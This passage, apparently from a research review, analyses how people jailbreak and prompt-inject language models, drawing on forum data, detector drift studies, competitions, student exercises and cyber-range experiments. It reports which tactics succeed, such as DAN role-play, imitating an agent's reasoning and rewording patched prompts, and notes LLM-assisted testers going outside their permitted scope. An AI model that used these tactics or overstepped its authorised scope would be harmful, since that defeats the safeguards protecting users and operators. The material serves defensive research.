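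where φᵢ is vᵢ for novices and dvᵢ/dt for experienced users, with negative values counted as zero, and m is the number of prompts on the site.

Suppose the site lists three prompts. The oldest has 600 net votes and gains 2 a day, a newer one has 300 and gains 18, and the newest has 100 and gains 20.

| Prompt | Net votes | Daily gain | Chosen by novices | Chosen by experienced users | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
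| Old favourite | 600 | 2 | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| Newer | 300 | 18 | 30% | 45% | 37.5% |
| Newest | 100 | 20 | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts for each day, each equally likely to come from a novice or an experienced user. This produced about 3,000 jailbreaks. They then relabelled the collection of Shen and colleagues and added about 900 jailbreaks from it. They attached a harmful request to each prompt that lacked one. For ordinary traffic, they used 19,650 harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models.

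They then trained a detector on the first month of this stream and left it unchanged. When set to wrongly flag one ordinary request in a thousand, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A version retrained weekly on its own labels missed 0.3% over the whole period. Piet and colleagues conclude that general-purpose jailbreaks do drift, but slowly enough for a detector to keep up without further human labels.

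Part of that drift comes from their assumptions, since the attacker model generated roughly 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks. For example, if the three prompts in the table keep gaining votes at the same rates for 30 days, their totals become 660, 840 and 700. The old favourite's share of the even mix drops from 32.5% to 17.5%, and the newest prompt's share rises from 30% to 41%. The attack distribution shifts a good deal even though no chatbot has refused a request, no company has released a patch and nobody has written a new prompt.

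The votes and the arrival of new prompts on the site were real, but the link between votes and use is an assumption, as is the even split between novices and experienced users. With nine novices to every experienced user, the old favourite's share in the table would be 54.5% instead of 32.5%, and a detector trained on it would presumably keep working for longer. Shen and colleagues also note that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, much of the later change in the modelled stream came from shifting votes on old prompts, some of which would have "appeared" in the stream months after their authors posted them.

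Piet and colleagues report no check of the model against the choices of real users. While removing harmful requests from the WildChat conversations, they found 54 jailbreaks that people had actually used on a chatbot. Comparing these with the model's predicted shares for the same weeks would have been a start.

The model simulates only how attackers copy. Its users never fail, so they never reword a prompt, try another or give up, and their choices depend on what the crowd likes rather than on their own history h. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to get around it. People whose favourite prompt had stopped working would probably look for a replacement sooner than the votes suggest. If so, a frozen detector would decay faster than in this test.

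Piet and colleagues also tested the weekly-retrained detector on 2,800 prompts built with two programs that search for effective text by optimisation. The detector had caught nearly all the human-written jailbreaks, but it caught only 9% of the prompts from one program and 12% of those from the other. Both programs could defeat a small open model about three-quarters of the time. Judging by this detector, at least, their prompts were very little like the jailbreaks people had been sharing.

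### Are attacks getting more complex?

A much larger study suggests the opposite. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed about 104,000 conversations, drawn from 2.2 million in six public collections. The collections include WildChat and the logs of two public red-teaming events at the hacker convention DEF CON. The researchers examined whether people's attacks were more elaborate than ordinary conversation, or became more elaborate over time.

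They calculated 12 measures of the complexity of each message, such as its length, its range of vocabulary, its reading level and how far a computer could compress it. To compare two groups of messages they used Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X is the score of a random message from one group and Y the score of a random message from the other. A δ of 0 means neither group tends to score higher. Across 36 comparisons between successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful ones and normal conversations, the average was 0.016. Only three comparisons exceeded 0.15 in size, the researchers' threshold for a difference worth noticing. The largest, 0.20, was for length, so a successful jailbreak message was longer than a normal one about 60% of the time.

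The complexity of users' messages also stayed flat in WildChat, the only collection with dates over a long enough period. Their toxicity hardly changed either, while the chatbot's responses became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues argue that people are "stuck" at a level of complexity no higher than that of ordinary conversation, and that defences are improving while attacks are not. They dispute the common view that this is an arms race, and worry more that academic researchers might publish an attack that ordinary users would never have invented.

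This seems hard to reconcile with a detector whose miss rate grew more than 25-fold in nine months. The results may differ because the studies measured different things, observed different people, or covered different periods.

Much of the difference between these results comes from what was measured. A detector fails on wording unlike its training data, while a complexity score depends on how long, varied or regular the wording is. When a company blocks one role-play story, attackers can replace it with another of the same length and reading level. They could therefore keep adapting for years without changing any of the 12 scores. Stable complexity is evidence against escalation, but it doesn't show whether attackers change their prompts.

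The studies also observed different people, because they defined jailbreaks differently. Creo and colleagues count a conversation as an attempted jailbreak if an automatic classifier rates the user's messages as toxic, and as a successful one if it also rates the chatbot's responses as toxic. This definition can include people who swear at a chatbot and may miss people who politely coax it into writing malware. When Piet and colleagues searched WildChat, they fed the prompts to another model and read the 1,200 that produced toxic output. Only 54, or 4.5%, were jailbreaks by their narrower definition. If a similar proportion holds for the conversations that Creo and colleagues classed as jailbreaks, then Creo and colleagues' averages mostly describe rude or sexual chat, which is probably about as complex as any other chat.

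The period explains little, since the dated evidence in both studies includes much of 2023. However, one of Creo and colleagues' comparisons may reflect change over a longer time. The largest differences they found between any two collections were between the DEF CON events of 2023 and 2024, with a δ of −0.45 for conversation length and 0.39 for compression. They infer from this that different kinds of user are alike, because the biggest gap lay within one community. It might equally mean that the community changed in a year, or that the second event had different rules.

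More recent tests with experts do look like an arms race. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) describes models for which the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The testers still broke every system, and Davies describes attackers and defenders as evolving together. The two accounts may describe different populations. Casual users may stop when they meet a stronger safeguard, which would keep the average complexity of their attempts flat, while paid experts keep going and develop more elaborate attacks. The experts would barely affect an average over millions of conversations.

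### Old prompts on new models

Comparing successive versions of the same prompt might show learning more clearly. Liu and colleagues tested four versions of DAN, using each in 200 attempts to get answers to forbidden questions.

| Version | Date on the website | Successful attempts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | February 25, 2023 | 93 |
| 7.0 | February 25, 2023 | 196 |
| 8.6 | February 25, 2023 | 197 |
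| 9.0 | March 6, 2023 | 200 |

Liu and colleagues collected the prompts up to late April 2023 and then tested all four versions on the same models. The success rate more than doubled over a few revisions, but this may not mean that people improved the prompt, because by then OpenAI had had the most time to study the oldest version. Liu and colleagues attribute that version's low score to OpenAI having gradually recognised and blocked such prompts.

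The scores therefore mix two processes, people's improvements to the prompt and OpenAI's improvements to its safeguards. If version 5.0 would have succeeded 195 times on the ChatGPT of the day it was written, then people had learned almost nothing about writing stronger prompts, and each revision only restored what a patch had taken away. If it would have succeeded only 93 times on that same ChatGPT, the revisions did make the prompt stronger. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to run old and new versions of the prompt on both the old model and the new one, and Liu and colleagues had results only for the new model.

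The dates don't help here, because three of the four versions have the same one, which is probably when somebody uploaded them to JailbreakChat rather than when they were written. The selection may also be biased, because failed revisions are less likely to reach a website that collects working prompts.

Shen and colleagues isolated the effect of patching by trying the same prompts on three date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5. The figures are the average share of attempts that succeeded.

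| GPT-3.5 version | Prompts from the 11 large families | Sample from the other families | Same questions with no jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 64.4% | 41.0% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 61.4% | 41.3% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 16.2% | 41.6% |

A comparison in December would have shown newer prompts to be far stronger than these, even if their writers were no more skilled. The November version answered as many plain forbidden questions as before, but refused even a simple sum when the sum came with one of the blocked jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreaks by their wording.

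That safeguard worked best against the well-known families, which had done slightly better than the small families before November and did worse afterwards. Three prompts from the small families, two of them from Discord, still worked in more than 80% of attempts. Popularity apparently made a prompt easier to block, so the Discord users who asked for secrecy would have had good reason to.

After the patch, Shen and colleagues used software to reword the blocked prompts or introduce errors into them. The software usually needed fewer than ten tries to beat a prompt's earlier score, and the best result rose from 47.7% back to 85.7%. So a patch can greatly reduce the success rate of known prompts and still be easy to get around by rewording them. A test with software can't show whether real users reworded their prompts, looked for others or gave up.

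### What people don't post

People post finished prompts to forums. JailbreakChat vetted uploads before listing them, and even an unvetted forum post usually shows an attempt that its author thought worth sharing. The earlier refusals are missing, as are the people who tried and got nowhere. Researchers who estimated p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from shared prompts would get a figure far above what most people experience. They would also learn almost nothing about when people quit or switch tactics, because that requires individual trajectories like those from competitions and interviews.

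Changes in what people post can be just as misleading. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about jailbreak prompts fell from 3.8% of the total in March 2023 to 0.4% later in the record, and posts about DAN and similar characters fell from 2.0% to 0.3%. People may have kept jailbreaking even as they posted about it less. Dai and colleagues stress that people post about what seems new to them or stirs strong feelings, so a topic can fade from a forum while the activity itself becomes routine. They found a similar fall in posts about programming, although people kept using ChatGPT to program. Jailbreaking enthusiasts may also have moved to their own forums.

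The records miss an unknown amount of jailbreak activity in private channels. Shen and colleagues searched a public directory of Discord servers for "ChatGPT" and chose from the 20 largest matches. A small group of friends or a criminal ring would not be on that list.

Some attackers may be holding their best techniques back altogether. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, from July 2026, sets out the reasoning in a simple model. Using a jailbreak exposes it to discovery and patching, and a more capable model is worth more to a criminal. An attacker with a strong jailbreak might therefore wait. If the jailbreak has a half-life of h months, and the capabilities of models double every τ months, then the expected value of waiting Δ months is

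U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works. The second is the value of a working jailbreak at that point, and it assumes that each doubling of capability adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

Δ* = max(0, h / ln 2 − τ)

The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. With that figure, the answer depends on the half-life as follows.

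| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | 99% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

If attackers reason like this, defenders see only the jailbreaks that nobody thought worth saving, and current safeguards look stronger than they are. The essay adds that some skilled groups may not have started looking for jailbreaks, because today's models aren't useful enough to them.

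The conclusion depends heavily on h. A secret jailbreak should outlast a public one, and the essay compares it to secret software flaws, which last a median of about five years by one estimate. But a software flaw stays in the code until somebody fixes it, while AI companies replace whole models every few months. The winning attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed rarely worked on other models. If jailbreaks transfer as poorly to a company's next model, h is short and waiting is a mistake.

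The model also assumes a single choice between using a jailbreak now and using it later. A careful criminal could instead use it quietly a few times a week, keeping most of its secrecy and getting the money sooner. For a half-life of six months, the gain from waiting is only about a fifth, which a modest preference for getting the money early would cancel. The essay cites no documented case of stockpiling, only the judgement that it is "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups do it. Shen and colleagues saw a milder form of this behaviour in Discord users who hid their prompts from the public but kept using them.

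### The closure of a large forum

In December 2025, Reddit shut down r/ChatGPTJailbreak, one of the three forums that Shen and colleagues had studied. It had about 13,500 members when they collected their data and more than 229,000 when it closed. According to the technology news site PiunikaWeb, Reddit gave no warning and cited its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site.

The ban could serve as a natural experiment because it removed a major channel between attackers without any researcher arranging it. If newcomers depend on a large public forum for their techniques, fewer of them should get past a chatbot's safeguards after the ban, and a new prompt should take longer to become common. If they can easily find the same prompts elsewhere, little should change. A company could look for either pattern in its own logs.

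No one seems to have measured what happened so far. PiunikaWeb reported that displaced members were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but gave no numbers. Research on earlier Reddit bans suggests caution with such reports. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) compared activity on Voat, a rival site, in the 90 days before and after Reddit banned several communities between 2015 and 2019.

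Interactions in the Voat counterpart of FatPeopleHate, a community for mocking fat people, rose from 180 to 46,750, but the share about moving from Reddit fell from 3.8% to 0.6%. In GreatAwakening, a conspiracy community, activity rose about tenfold and complaints about bans and censorship became slightly more common, but talk of moving didn't clearly increase. In CringeAnarchy, activity had already begun to rise before the ban. The amount of talk about moving therefore didn't reliably indicate how busy the new site became, and neither measured whether the same people had moved. Automatic searches for such talk were also unreliable, since only about a fifth of the passages they flagged were about moving.

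Earlier studies that Ahmed reviews did look for the same users on both sites, or tracked communities that had moved to their own websites. FatPeopleHate and GreatAwakening both moved only in part, and GreatAwakening rebuilt more of its old social ties. Two other communities lost participants after moving, though some of what remained became more extreme. A jailbreak forum might likewise lose most of its casual members, leaving the committed ones somewhere harder to observe. Based on Shen and colleagues' figures, the large majority of members would be casual.

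The comparison has limits, because those communities existed for conversation and needed an audience. A jailbreaker can save a prompt to a file and never join another forum, so counting arrivals on Discord could understate how many former members still use what they learned. The timing is also a problem. PiunikaWeb reported in the same article that the social network X would forbid jailbreaking in its terms of service from January 15, 2026. AI companies also kept updating their models. A drop in jailbreaks early that year could have come from any of these changes, so a researcher would need a comparison group, such as attackers who write in a language rarely used on the forum.

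## What competitions, interviews and hacking exercises show

A log of one person's hacking session includes the failed attempts that a forum post leaves out. Researchers collect such logs in competitions, where strangers attack the same systems for prizes, and in hacking exercises, where skilled people spend a day or two trying to break into a practice network. In interviews, people explain why and how they attack. These methods can capture individuals learning, switching and giving up, but published analyses rarely report all three, and the organisers' rules affect what people do.

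### A competition that kept the failed attempts

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a three-week public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan AI. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models working as agents in 41 scenarios, such as sorting email or fixing code. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of text the agent would read, such as a message or a code comment. A successful prompt injection had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, not reveal this to the user.

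Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to have it scored. The organisers recorded every try, which they called a "chat", and every request for a score, which they called a "submission".

| What the organisers counted | Number | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Submissions | 67,634 | 12.8% |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 | – |

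Participants therefore submitted about one chat in four. A researcher with only the submissions would overestimate the chance of success per try fourfold. The researcher would also miss the attempts that matter most for studying learning, because people mostly learn from responses they decide not to submit. Suppose a participant tries role-play three times, is refused each time, then switches to obfuscation and submits the result. The submissions would include only the last of these four attempts, so the researcher wouldn't see the switch.

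The published figures still understate persistence, because the organisers removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario. That makes sense for counting distinct attacks, but it hides anyone who sent the same prompt again in the hope of a different response. Resending can be a reasonable tactic. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, so some failed attacks would presumably have worked on another try.

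People also could not argue with the agent, because each attack had one chance to work and the next attempt started afresh. The record can show how they revised an attack between attempts, but not how they would have steered a conversation.

Dziemian and colleagues don't report how often individuals switched tactics or when they stopped. They gave the full data to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, which could calculate both.

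### Persistence and learning among competitors

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the chats, averaging roughly 4,800 each, or more than 200 a day. The other 414 averaged about 80 each. The overall average of 585 is far from both groups' averages, so a simulator built to match it could resemble almost none of the participants.

The top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the successes. If the same people led in both attempts and successes, they succeeded about as often per chat as everyone else and had more successes because they tried more. That would suggest they learned little from thousands of attempts, unless they also chose harder targets. Targets differed widely in difficulty, with attacks succeeding in 8.5% of chats with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of chats with Claude Opus 4.5.

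Successful attacks on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants as a group didn't clearly improve. Individuals may still have learned, but their progress could have been hidden if they moved on to harder scenarios as they got better, or if newcomers replaced skilled people who left. The organisers also introduced new scenarios partway through, which could have had the same effect. Separating these possibilities would require data on individuals that accounts for the difficulty of each target.

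The evidence that some people reused what worked is clearer. Dziemian and colleagues looked for successful attacks that were nearly identical in wording and meaning. The largest cluster contained 63 attacks, all written by one person, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The next three clusters listed also came from one person each. These four people carried a successful technique from one goal to the next, as a tactic library does, but there is no sign that they shared it with others, and the prize money gave them a reason not to. A fifth cluster came from nine people, who may have known the technique before the competition.

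Participants as a whole didn't concentrate on the tactics with the highest success rates. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to classify the attempts under 27 tactics, and attempts used about four tactics each on average. About half the attempts gave the agent a plausible justification for the harmful action, and 3.5% of these succeeded. Text that imitated the agent's reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3%, but appeared in only 5% of attempts. Redefining words to make a harmful action seem harmless succeeded 1.9% of the time, yet people used it two and a half times as often as the most successful tactic.

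A bandit algorithm that tracked only these rates would have moved away from redefining words. But the comparison doesn't prove that individuals failed to learn, because tactics that suit one scenario may be useless in another. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few prolific participants who stuck to one tactic could also account for many of its uses.

Participants who practised on weak models might also have collected many techniques that were useless against strong ones. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model.

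Participants who failed could change targets as well as tactics. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, so the average person attacked roughly four of the 13. The competition made switching easy because it hid the models' names and let participants move freely between them. An automated attacker that works on one assigned target until its budget runs out cannot switch.

### What the prizes rewarded

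*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger competition on the same platform. Between March 8 and April 6, 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The paper gives an average success rate of 12.7%, but that rate is measured per user session, and one session probably contained several attempts.

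The organisers divided $171,800 among several leaderboards, which rewarded the number of successes, speed and being the first to break a target. Competitors who want the most successes should reuse whatever works, while those who want to be fast should start with known techniques. Those who want to be first have to find something new and keep it secret until it succeeds. A simulator fitted to the combined record would reproduce a mixture of these habits, in proportions that depend partly on how the organisers split the money.

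The organisers released new scenarios each week, which gave participants a regular reason to come back. A hobbyist whose favourite jailbreak has stopped working has no such reason, so return visits during a competition are a poor guide to how many people come back after a patch. Competitors also don't risk losing an account that they use for other things.

### Students with two hours

Most people who try a jailbreak won't make hundreds of attempts. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to casual use by giving 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian language model. Their assigned tasks included getting the model to reveal a hidden word or give harmful information. The students succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations (13.6%).

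The researchers then labelled the tactics in each conversation by hand. The shares add up to more than 100% because many conversations used several.

| Tactic | Share of conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made triggers from earlier research | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| Misleading the model with false or gradually worsening context | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Impersonation or fiction | 51.0% | 15.1% |
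| Persuasion | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Overload or distraction | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Claims of special privileges | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Obfuscation | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| No recognisable tactic | 8.1% | 6.4% |

The students used impersonation and fiction most often, although misleading context and ready-made triggers succeeded more often. This is only weak evidence that they failed to learn. Misleading context did only about two percentage points better, based on 34 successes, and the difference could easily be chance. The ready-made triggers came from automated searches in earlier studies, and the students could not have produced their own in the time available. Among the tactics they could easily write themselves, impersonation and fiction came close to the best success rate. They used conflicting goals almost as often with less success, but those conversations often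 involved other tactics too.

The students rarely continued a conversation for long. The average conversation contained 2.85 messages, and the average successful one contained 3.02. Each student had about 28 conversations in two hours, starting or branching off a new one roughly every four minutes. The short session may have encouraged this, since students with more time could have argued for longer. Attacks on Minerva-7B also succeeded fairly often, so starting again was sensible.

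Attacks that students borrowed from others did well. DAN, a role-play prompt that spread through forums in 2023, succeeded in 7 of the 22 conversations where students used it, and the ready-made triggers succeeded in 12 of 51. These numbers are small, but they show why a trajectory can be misleading on its own. A student who pastes in DAN and succeeds at once looks like a quick learner, even though other people developed the prompt two years earlier.

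The students worked in groups, so they may also have learned from one another. If a record treats each conversation as independent, researchers can't tell whether several students thought of a tactic separately or one suggested it to the others. Large collections of prompts have a similar weakness. Giarrusso and colleagues drew on an earlier competition, HackAPrompt, which had gathered about 600,000 adversarial prompts. Researchers can use such a collection to list tactics, but to study learning they need to know who wrote each prompt and in what order.

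### What red-teamers say about their work

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, interviewed dozens of people who attack language models. They used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. They define red-teaming as a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits. It depends heavily on team effort and on what they call an "alchemist mindset". The comparison with alchemy suggests that red-teamers proceed by trial and error, without a reliable theory of why a given attack works.

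*Summon a demon and bind it* reports that people attack language models mainly out of curiosity and fun, and also out of some concern about the harm the models could do. The paper identifies 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

These motives matter for simulation because a person driven by curiosity may lose interest in a weakness after finding it, whereas a criminal would start using it. Most automated attackers are rewarded according to a judge's score, so repeating a success need not become less rewarding. Curiosity could also make people try unlikely ideas for longer than the success rate justifies. A designer might reproduce some of this behaviour by rewarding novelty, but would need human data to decide how quickly interest should fade.

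The emphasis on team effort supports the idea that attackers need a memory of other people's techniques, the m in π(a | h, m, g). It also suggests that competitions are an unusual setting in which to study attackers, because participants compete for prizes against people they might otherwise work with.

Interviews are better for uncovering motives than for measuring behaviour. People can explain why they abandoned an approach, but few could say accurately how many refusals they received first. They may also remember clever successes better than dull failures. Inie and colleagues' definition excludes malicious attackers, so their account of motives can't be assumed to apply to fraudsters. The account may also be partly dated, because an early version of their paper, *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, appeared in November 2023, when most people had fewer alternatives to attacking a model by hand.

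### Traps built around human habits

Some of the most detailed records of individual attackers come from exercises on ordinary computer networks. Like people attacking chatbots, the participants failed repeatedly against an unfamiliar system and had to choose among several possible ways forward in limited time.

In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether defenders could exploit attackers' mental habits. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded the work. In three rounds between July 2024 and March 2025, 61 people each had two eight-hour days to try to steal valuable data from a simulated small business. The network contained 38 virtual machines, 13 of them on the only complete route to the most protected targets.

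For two of the rounds, the team planted "triggers" in the network. A trigger is a file, account or setting that tempts an attacker into a particular mistake. The table shows the five triggers that people came across most often.

| Trigger | Bias it was meant to activate | People who came across it | Share of those who interacted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-protected decoy file | Sunk cost: continuing because of effort already spent | 18 | 56% |
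| Commands that secretly do something else | Confirmation bias and sunk cost: sticking with a belief or plan despite failures | 14 | 57% |
| Accounts that only look like administrators' | Base-rate neglect: trusting a striking cue over general odds | 13 | 69% |
| Note offering risky but quick credentials | Loss aversion: giving losses more weight than equal gains | 17 | 71% |
| Files with tempting names | Availability bias: favouring what comes easily to mind | 10 | 60% |

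The triggers appear to have slowed people down. In the second and third rounds, participants without triggers aimed 67.8% of their commands at machines on the route, compared with 49.5% for those with triggers. Those without triggers also got further into the network, though this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0495). Most of the 61 participants never got past the second of 12 stages.

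This doesn't show that the biases caused the delay, because the control group attacked a network with no planted distractions. Any convincing decoy might have wasted as much time, whether or not it exploited a bias. Results for individual triggers were mixed. The loss-aversion trigger drew more activity to the machine where the team had placed it, but the fake administrator accounts did not significantly change how people used such accounts, and the altered commands did not lead to more reconnection attempts. A stronger test would compare each trigger with a neutral decoy in the same place.

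### Repeating successes and abandoning failures

The GAMBiT team also designed "sensors", programs that estimate an attacker's biases from the record of their actions. The sensor for base-rate neglect tracks how people respond to success and failure, on the assumption that a biased attacker overreacts to the latest result instead of weighing everything seen so far.

| Last result | Next action | Score for base-rate neglect |
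|---|---|---|
| Success | Repeat it | Rises |
| Success | Try something else | Falls |
| Failure | Repeat it | Falls |
| Failure | Try something else | Rises |

These are rules for scoring behaviour. Beltz and colleagues don't report how often participants actually repeated successes or abandoned failures.

The rules also can't reliably separate bias from good learning. The two-tactic bandit described earlier was more likely to switch after a failure because the failure lowered its estimate of the tactic. Under the rules, it would often count as biased even though it weighed every result correctly. To detect an overreaction, researchers need to compare the size of a person's response with the size their whole history would justify, which requires a fitted learning rule.

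Another sensor raises its score for confirmation bias when an attacker keeps using an action that has worked less often than experts expected. After a run of failures, an attacker can therefore look prone to confirmation bias for trying again or to base-rate neglect for changing course. The five bias scores are also meant to add up to 1 when they reach the automated defender, so they can't represent an attacker with no bias.

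The team designed a sensor for cognitive flexibility but had not built it by the end of the project. The sensor was meant to record when people abandoned an unsuccessful approach, changed tools or explored another path, so it would have come closer to measuring strategy switches.

Other researchers could do the analysis themselves with the data released with *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025), which include keystrokes, timed command histories, personality tests and the participants' own notes. Hourly reports list the techniques each participant intended to use and those they actually used. In the later two rounds, participants also reported their reasoning and feelings, so a researcher could check whether frustration preceded a change of tactic.

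That analysis would have to allow for the rules of the exercise. The organisers updated the objectives every four hours, so some changes of direction were responses to new instructions rather than to failure. According to a related study, each participant attacked a separate copy of the network and had limited access to outside resources. Someone who would normally look up a technique or ask a friend may have had to work it out alone or do without. Researchers can also learn little about quitting from the exercise, because it ended after a fixed time.

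Selection also affects the sample. For the second and third rounds, 238 people expressed interest, 103 completed a skills test, 73 passed it and 42 finished the exercise. The people who struggled most with the test are missing from the attack data, though their behavior may best show how novices give up.

One participant's timeline shows more interactions with triggers on the second day. Beltz and colleagues suggest that time pressure, frustration and fatigue may have built up, which would not happen to an automated attacker. But the person may simply have come across more triggers later. Data from all the participants could test whether people repeat failed actions more often after 12 hours than after two.

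### Three meanings of loss aversion

Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, tried to infer loss aversion from attackers' notes from a two-day exercise in the same IARPA programme. They used GPT-4o to divide each person's notes into actions and to identify techniques for keeping access to a machine after breaking in. Security specialists call this "persistence", but it is different from trying again after a failure. They reasoned that attackers who fear losses would work harder to protect the access they already had.

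Participants used about 14 such techniques on average (range 6 to 27). Those who described themselves as less willing to take risks tended to use more (r = −0.43, p = 0.065). This link was statistically significant in a model that also included skill level and two measures of how people respond to gains and losses, but the model as a whole was not (p = 0.133). The sample was very small. The paper reports 17 participants, though its statistics imply 19.

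Even a stronger correlation would be hard to interpret. General caution isn't the same as loss aversion, and the two measures more closely related to gains and losses showed no clear link with the number of techniques. Keeping a way back into a machine is also good practice for a hacker, so a high count may reflect training.

The projects also define loss-averse behaviour differently. Hans and colleagues count installing more ways to keep access as loss-averse. The GAMBiT sensor counts it as a risk of detection, which a loss-averse attacker is assumed to avoid. The GAMBiT trigger treats grabbing risky credentials as loss-averse, on the theory that the slower route feels like a loss of time. The same person could therefore count as loss-averse on one measure and not on another. A claim that a simulated attacker "shows human loss aversion" would mean little unless it specified the behaviour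 and the population.

### Expert time and the effect of a deadline

For AI systems, the time experts need to find a jailbreak is a more direct measure. Davies described this time rising from 10 minutes to 7 hours for the UK's AI Security Institute, a 42-fold increase.

A change of this size affects what any timed exercise can observe. Suppose that experts find jailbreaks at a constant rate and that the average time needed is T. The chance of finding one within time t is then

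P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

| Time allowed | Average time needed: 10 minutes | Average time needed: 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Almost 100% | 25% |
| 8 hours | Almost 100% | 68% |
| 16 hours | Almost 100% | 90% |

With the older model, a two-hour session would show nearly every expert's full path to success. With the newer model, three-quarters of the sessions would end before the expert found anything, so nobody would know whether those experts were about to succeed, change approach or give up. Statisticians call such records censored and can still use them if the organisers note when and why each session ended. Counting every unfinished session as a decision to quit would make people appear far less persistent than they are.

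The constant rate is a simplification. It implies that an expert is no closer to success in the sixth hour than in the first, so if experts learn as they work, the figures would change.

Expert times help estimate p(t), the chance of success after a given amount of work, but not f(t), the time people are willing to spend. A hobbyist who could have broken the older model during a lunch break might give up on the newer one after an hour. The safeguard would then change who keeps trying as well as how long success takes.

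### Attackers who use language models

People who attack computer systems increasingly work with language models. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied how this changes penetration testing, in which people break into an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. In their survey of 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 159 had used language-model tools for this work in the previous year. The respondents were volunteers, nearly all apparently in mainland China, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere.

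The researchers also ran an experiment with 40 people, matched in pairs by experience. One person in each pair could use Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Everyone attacked a copy of the same network for eight hours and was paid the same amount, about $150, regardless of what they found.

| Result | With a language model | Without |
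|---|---|---|
| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People who reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with the model found more in 18 of the 20 pairs. But someone working without a model got the highest score, which accounted for how serious the findings were.

Attack paths were more alike among people with a model. Of the 13 who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same web application. Two of the three people who reached it without a model went through a network gateway instead. Nobody with a model got in that way, and only one person's model tried to, after explicit guidance from its user.

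The overlap in findings supports the same conclusion. The group with models made 306 confirmed findings, but only 104 were distinct, so an average of 2.9 people made each one, compared with 1.8 in the group without models. Some of this difference would arise anyway, because people who find more in the same network will overlap more. Still, the group without models made 16 findings that nobody with a model made, including one in the most serious category.

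Human decisions could break the pattern. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 times when a person stepped in to approve, direct, correct or restrict the model, about one every eight and a half minutes per participant. After 351 of these interventions (31%), the model moved to a different attack path. That is about 18 changes per person, one of the few published counts of something like strategy switches. The count leaves out switches the model made on its own, and there is no matching count for the people who worked alone.

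The plan of attack changed after 44.5% of interventions in which people gave the model a direction or set a limit, compared with 16.1% of other interventions. People may have stepped in when an approach was already failing, so the model might have changed course anyway in some of these cases.

The models also played a part in decisions about whether to give up. One participant's model reported that it had run out of options, but it later reached the internal network after the participant asked it to keep looking. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped. Without a model, both would have had to decide alone whether anything was left to try.

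Yu and colleagues also let the same model attack the network alone, in a single run. It made 22 findings, more than the average person with or without a model, but it kept working on one vulnerable website and never reached the internal network. A participant whose model had stalled on the same website redirected it to the web application that most of the others used, and got in. In this case, the person helped by knowing when to leave a path that was still producing minor findings.

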